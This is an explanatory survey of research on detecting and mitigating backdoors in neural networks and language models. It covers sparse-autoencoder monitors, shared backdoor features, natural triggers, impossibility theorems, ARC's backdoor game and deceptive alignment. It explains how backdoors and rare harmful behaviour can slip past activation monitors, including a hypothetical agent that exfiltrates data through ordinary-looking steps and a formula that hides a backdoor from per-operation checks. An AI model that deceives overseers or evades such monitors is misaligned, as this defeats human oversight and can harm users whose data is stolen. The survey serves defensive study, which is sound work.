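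*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* uses public sparse autoencoders with between about 16,000 and 131,000 features. Suppose a model has a million equally strong features, the most common is active on every token, and frequency falls in proportion to 1/rank, which is roughly the pattern described in the section on real activations. A dictionary of 65,536 features would ideally contain those active, on average, at least once in 65,536 tokens. The other 934,000 would remain in the reconstruction error and account for about 19% of the total squared activity. With 16,384 features in the dictionary, the share left out would be about 29%.

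If a sparse autoencoder has no feature for a behaviour, most of that behaviour may end up in the reconstruction error, where a monitor that reads only the named features would miss it. If the dictionary had 65,536 random directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates, the closest one to a new direction would typically have a cosine of 0.07 with it and could account for only 0.5% of its squared length. Learned directions are not random, and several can combine, so a real dictionary may absorb more. Measuring the length of the error might reveal the behaviour, but the error would also contain every other rare feature and any inaccuracy in the strengths of the common ones.

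An autoencoder trained on a clean model may also miss a backdoor added later, because its training data included none of the activations that the backdoor produces. Johnston and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original Llama model to examine its quirky versions. For each test input, they counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted set. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737, about the same as the 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. Across tasks and layers, the two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99, so the autoencoders did not help on tasks where ordinary activation distances failed.

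### Features shared across backdoors

A backdoor may still use features that the clean model already has, and different backdoors may use the same ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tested this with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, listing for each the ten features that changed most between the clean and backdoored models. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

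Changing these features often changed the behaviour. For a different backdoor, which made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, suppressing one feature reduced the success rate by 96 percentage points. Strengthening another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of clean prompts. No single feature worked for every backdoor, and the effects were weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model.

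To test detection, the researchers trained classifiers on ten features from a jailbreak backdoor, then applied them unchanged to other backdoors. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed, so the classifiers could not separate the groups by topic. The reported average AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

Those averages include the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training data, and for each model they match the results of the better of two classifiers. The last two columns of the table show each classifier's average, recalculated over the other five fine-tuned backdoors.

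| Model | Reported average | Random forest, unseen backdoors | Support vector machine, unseen backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.700 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.496 | 0.558 |

The features therefore carried some information about unseen backdoors in the Gemma and Qwen models, but little or none on average in Llama. On the weight-edited backdoor, tested only in Qwen3-8B, both classifiers scored 0.523. The best single feature for each backdoor did better, averaging between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would need triggered examples to know which feature to use.

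The difference-of-means direction for one backdoor transferred less well in most models, with averages between 0.47 and 0.67. This is consistent with backdoors that share some components but shift activations in different overall directions.

The shared features failed on a backdoor that the model had generalised from indirect examples. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with content from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever a prompt was dated 2027. None of the five shared features was strongly active or reliably controlled this behaviour. Only two features controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, which also occur in ordinary prompts.

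## Are some rare behaviours indistinguishable from ordinary rare features?

Yes. Without assumptions about the data or the behaviour, no detector can tell every backdoor from an ordinary rare feature, because the same data could contain either. All working detectors rely on such assumptions, and each leaves out some dangerous behaviours. A harmful act made entirely of ordinary steps may be especially hard to catch, because it need not involve any unusual feature.

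### Triggers that are already in the data

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues against treating backdoored training examples as outliers. Robust statistics can find corrupted data because it assumes the clean data have a known form, such as a roughly Gaussian distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a trigger could be something that photographs sometimes contain anyway.

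Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A tennis ball works as a trigger without any tampering, because ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class. Adding a small ball to another picture can change the classifier's prediction to that label. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made classifiers more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes similar natural backdoors in image and language models that nobody had poisoned.

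Suppose one person photographs cats that happen to be wearing hats, and another pastes hats onto cats to plant a backdoor. If the two datasets are identical, any detector that sees only the data, however complicated, must give the same answer for both and so be wrong about one. Activations don't help, since the same training data and procedure produce the same models. The earlier Outlier Pursuit calculation had this problem too, because harmless prompts in an unusual language had the same leverage as triggered ones.

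This argument is about where a feature came from. A defender can still discover that hats change the model's answers and decide this is unacceptable, whoever caused it. But that decision requires a definition of unacceptable behaviour, which rarity alone does not provide.

### Detection without assumptions

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, calculate how much data a detector would need if it had to work against every attack. Their detector knows the distribution of clean data exactly. It receives N training examples and has to decide whether an attacker replaced some of them. Clean and backdoored examples may come from any two distributions that overlap by at most a fraction β. To keep the error probability at or below α, N must be at least roughly

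√(β|X| log(1/(2α))),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For CIFAR-10, with β = 0.1% and α = 10%, this is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples. With infinitely many possible inputs, no detector can do better than guessing in the worst case.

A simple attack shows where the square root comes from. Suppose every possible image is equally likely in the clean data, and the attacker draws images only from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Until some image appears twice, the sample looks random with or without the attack. Repeats become likely only when N, the number of images sampled, is close to the square root of the number of images in the secret set.

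Real photographs are very different from randomly generated pixels, and Pichler and colleagues note that detectors succeed in specific settings. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a related impossibility result for cases where ordinary and anomalous inputs could each fall in any of many separate regions.

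### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by four assumptions.

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE depend on poisoned and clean examples being separable in the network's activations. An attacker who knows this can design a backdoor that keeps them from separating. Other defences depend on the trigger having a particular form, such as a small change to the image, which excludes triggers like a hat on a cat.

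A third group assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. This assumption often holds when the labels are wrong, but it can fail in a "clean-label" attack, where the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

The fourth assumption is that each feature the model needs appears in more training examples than the attacker can poison. A defence can then ignore any rarer feature and guarantee that no attack within that limit succeeds. Outlier Pursuit's incoherence condition is a similar assumption. Both assumptions fail on real data, where many useful features appear in only a few examples.

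It is hard to know how often these failures would occur in practice. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption and tie it to the attack's success. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". A feature's *support* is the set of training examples that have it, so a trigger's support includes all the poisoned examples.

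To define a feature's *strength*, they imagine training many models on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on held-out examples with the feature when the training subset contains exactly k others with it. The output here is the classification margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more training example with the feature. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each new picture of it helps the model recognise others. "Grass" is a weak one.

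If p examples contain the trigger and each training subset is a fraction α of the data, a typical subset contains αp of those examples. The assumption is that the trigger's strength at αp exceeds that of every other feature with support p by at least some margin δ. The reasoning is that the trigger does nothing when no training examples contain it and works when p do, so the gain from adding examples must be large somewhere between 0 and p. But it may not be large at αp, where the method measures it.

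To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they use datamodels. A datamodel approximates the trained model's output on an example z by adding up one weight for each training example in the subset. The strength of a feature is then roughly the average, over examples z that have it, of

(mean weight of training examples with the feature) − (mean weight of those without it).

Poisoned examples should help one another more than clean examples help them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the margin δ is large enough compared with the error in the datamodels, the poisoned examples are the only set of size p that maximises this quantity, so they can be identified under these assumptions. The required margin grows in proportion to p.

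Finding the maximum exactly is too slow, and the defender doesn't know p, so the researchers ran a local search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several set sizes. They gave high scores to the examples that appeared most often in the solutions, then removed the top 10% (20% in one case) and retrained.

The experiments covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on triggered images for four of them, so higher is better. Inverse self-paced learning is a defence based on the third assumption above.

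| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 12.9% | 13.6% | not reported | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, adversarially altered images, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

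The strongest-feature method was the only one that kept accuracy on triggered images above 83% in all eight attacks. It was slightly worse than inverse self-paced learning in six of them and reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The second attack in the table also shows how the assumption can fail. The researchers first trained each model on half of the data, and the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of only 0.609. With that much data, extra poisoned examples no longer changed the output, presumably because the models had already fully learned the backdoor. When they trained each model on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. A defender would not know which subset size to choose, and every experiment required training 100,000 models.

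The assumption excludes any backdoor weaker than a natural feature of the same size. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because, they argue, the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the backdoor first. This reasoning works if every trigger is equally harmful, but a rare dog breed can be a stronger feature than a trigger that makes a model leak passwords, and only the password trigger is dangerous. The method also removes its quota of examples even from a clean dataset, where the strongest features are all natural.

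### A game between attacker and defender

A different theory asks when a defender can recognise a trigger as it reaches a finished model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game over a class of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x\*.
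3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the function completely. But if the attacker could also choose the trigger, they could pick two equally natural functions that disagree on one input, and the defender could not tell which was backdoored. Drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen f removes this symmetry.

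For example, suppose each function answers "yes" to every number above some threshold. To change the answer at x\*, the attacker must move the threshold past it, which changes the answer for every number between the old and new thresholds. Those numbers can make up at most a fraction ε of inputs, so x\* must be close to the new threshold. A defender who flags inputs that close to the new threshold catches every valid trigger and raises a false alarm on at most a fraction 2ε of ordinary inputs.

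Christiano and colleagues prove that, in general, a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold gives "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger.

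The defender wins by learning a new function from a limited sample of the given function's answers. If ε is small, the sample probably contains no input where f and f\* disagree, so the new function should predict f's answer at the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes the majority prediction, and flags the input if that prediction differs from the given function's answer.

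The attacker wins when ε is large because of the same ambiguity as with the hats. If the class can produce every pattern of answers on d equally likely inputs, changing the answer on one input, a fraction 1/d of them, produces another function that is just as plausible as the original.

The proof puts the defender's error at about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With 8 billion parameters, keeping the error to 1% would require a backdoor that affects no more than one input in 12 trillion. Learning often works better than such bounds suggest, so a real defender might achieve the same error with a more common trigger.

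### Possible in principle, but not always efficient

The voting defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if it has a defence that runs in polynomial time. They show that any class with an efficient learning algorithm is efficiently defendable, because that algorithm can replace the slow one.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at each step until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the bits are random, a leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of inputs. Suppose x\* reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and depth k in the backdoored one. The trees then disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of inputs. If ε is one in a trillion, j + k must be at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach depth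 20, so j is probably below 20 and k above it. The defender can therefore run the backdoored tree once on each input and flag any that reaches depth 20.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) also shows that, under standard assumptions, cryptography can be used to build backdoors that no efficient defender can detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot make a backdoor undetectable in this way. If training can teach the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. But the defender first has to obtain triggered examples, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem.

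The theory assumes a randomly chosen trigger, which is its main weakness as a guide to deception. ARC is interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. In that case, the model's own reasoning determines the trigger. Training a new model on the old one's answers might also recreate the deception, since ordinary training produced it originally. ARC suggests that records of how the model was trained could make detection easier.

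### Common features in an unusual combination

So far, the dangerous behaviour has had a trigger or feature of its own. But an AI agent might read customer records, compress some files and upload files to an outside server. Each step is part of its normal work, but together they could amount to data theft, even if no attacker has planted anything.

If the direction for each step lies in the bulk subspace, any sum of those directions does too. The theft then has a residual score of zero, like the point (3, 3, 0) in the small table, no matter how rare the combination of steps is.

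Distance from the mean may not help either. Let three coordinates be +1 when a step is present and −1 when it is absent. Suppose ordinary inputs contain either none of the steps or exactly two, and these four possibilities are equally common:

| Input | Read records | Compress | Upload | Squared distance from the mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Read and compress | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
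| Read and upload | +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| Compress and upload | −1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| All three (theft) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |

Over the ordinary inputs, each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair has a covariance of 0. Whitening therefore changes nothing, and the theft has the same Mahalanobis distance as every ordinary input. PCA fitted to the ordinary inputs gives no preferred direction. With labelled examples, a defender could use the sum of the coordinates, which is 3 for the theft and at most 1 otherwise.

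### Do joint statistics solve the problem?

The last column shows that a joint statistic, which depends on several features together, can detect what distance measures do not. The product of the three coordinates separates the theft perfectly without labels if the defender knows which three to multiply, but a layer with 4,096 coordinates has about 11 billion possible triples.

Flagging any new combination of features can also flag harmless inputs. Suppose a model has 10,000 equally common features, each input activates 50 of them independently, and the trusted set contains a million inputs. An average pair of features would appear together about 25 times in that set, so a new pair would be informative. An average triple would appear only 0.12 times. Each new harmless input would contain about 17,000 new triples, so flagging new triples would flag every input. Real features tend to occur in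 related groups, which would lower this number, but many are also much rarer than in this example.

In *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2021) collected photographs of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings, such as ships on water and ships on grass. They applied a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how pairs of features vary together, and set its threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. It flagged 63.5% of ships on grass, but also 61.8% of ships on water. For cars, it flagged 68.9% on snow and 65.2% on streets. It flagged 90% of ships indoors, but the collection has only a handful of them. The detector seems to have responded mainly to differences between FOCUS and ImageNet other than the uncommon settings. The classifiers were clearly less accurate on objects in uncommon settings, so these combinations of object and setting did affect their output.

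A detector also can't use information that the network never learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks, even a linear classifier trained on both ordinary and anomalous examples could not fully separate the harder cases, though a nonlinear classifier might have done better.

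Li and colleagues also found that keeping only the most useful principal components raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But components chosen for one kind of anomaly made other kinds harder to detect, and choosing them required examples of the anomaly.

A defender who flags activations with low probability density is not guaranteed to find the anomalous ones, even with a perfect model of the full joint distribution. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) explains that density depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, replacing each value of a bell-shaped variable with its percentile loses no information but makes the density the same everywhere, so no value looks unusual. Calling low-density inputs anomalous therefore assumes that the chosen coordinates are the right ones.

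### Must a behaviour leave a trace somewhere?

A dangerous behaviour has to affect the output, so in a limited sense it must differ from ordinary behaviour somewhere in the computation. If two inputs produce different outputs, their activations must differ at every layer that alone determines everything after it, because identical activations there would produce identical outputs. One method may detect a difference that another misses. In the earlier contextual-trigger test, functional attribution detected a backdoor that activation distances had nearly missed.

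But the computation also differs between any two harmless inputs with different outputs. The reply establishes that a difference exists, not that it is large, lies outside the bulk subspace or looks unusual, or that a defender could find it without examples.

A formula that Christiano and colleagues credit to Thomas Read shows how well common components can hide a rare result. In a version with four yes-or-no inputs, the original function answers "yes" when x₃ and x₄ are both "yes". The backdoored one is

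((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

The two disagree only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are "yes" and x₄ is "no". The same pattern works for any number of inputs. However long the formula, every "and" and "or" receives each possible pair of values at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. A monitor that checks each operation separately would find nothing unusual, even if the disagreement occurs only once in a trillion inputs.

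Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor. In the four-input case, it is equivalent to

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄).

With 41 inputs, the first bracket would contain 40 variables and be "yes" for about one in a trillion random inputs. A monitor could easily flag that "yes", but the original formula never computes the bracket separately. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might begin by rewriting the computation, but they give no general method for doing so.

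Some harmful behaviour produces the same activations as harmless behaviour. For example, an agent might delete a folder after reading that a backup exists. If the backup is corrupted but nothing in the input reveals this, the model's activations are the same as if the backup were sound, even though the deletion loses the data.
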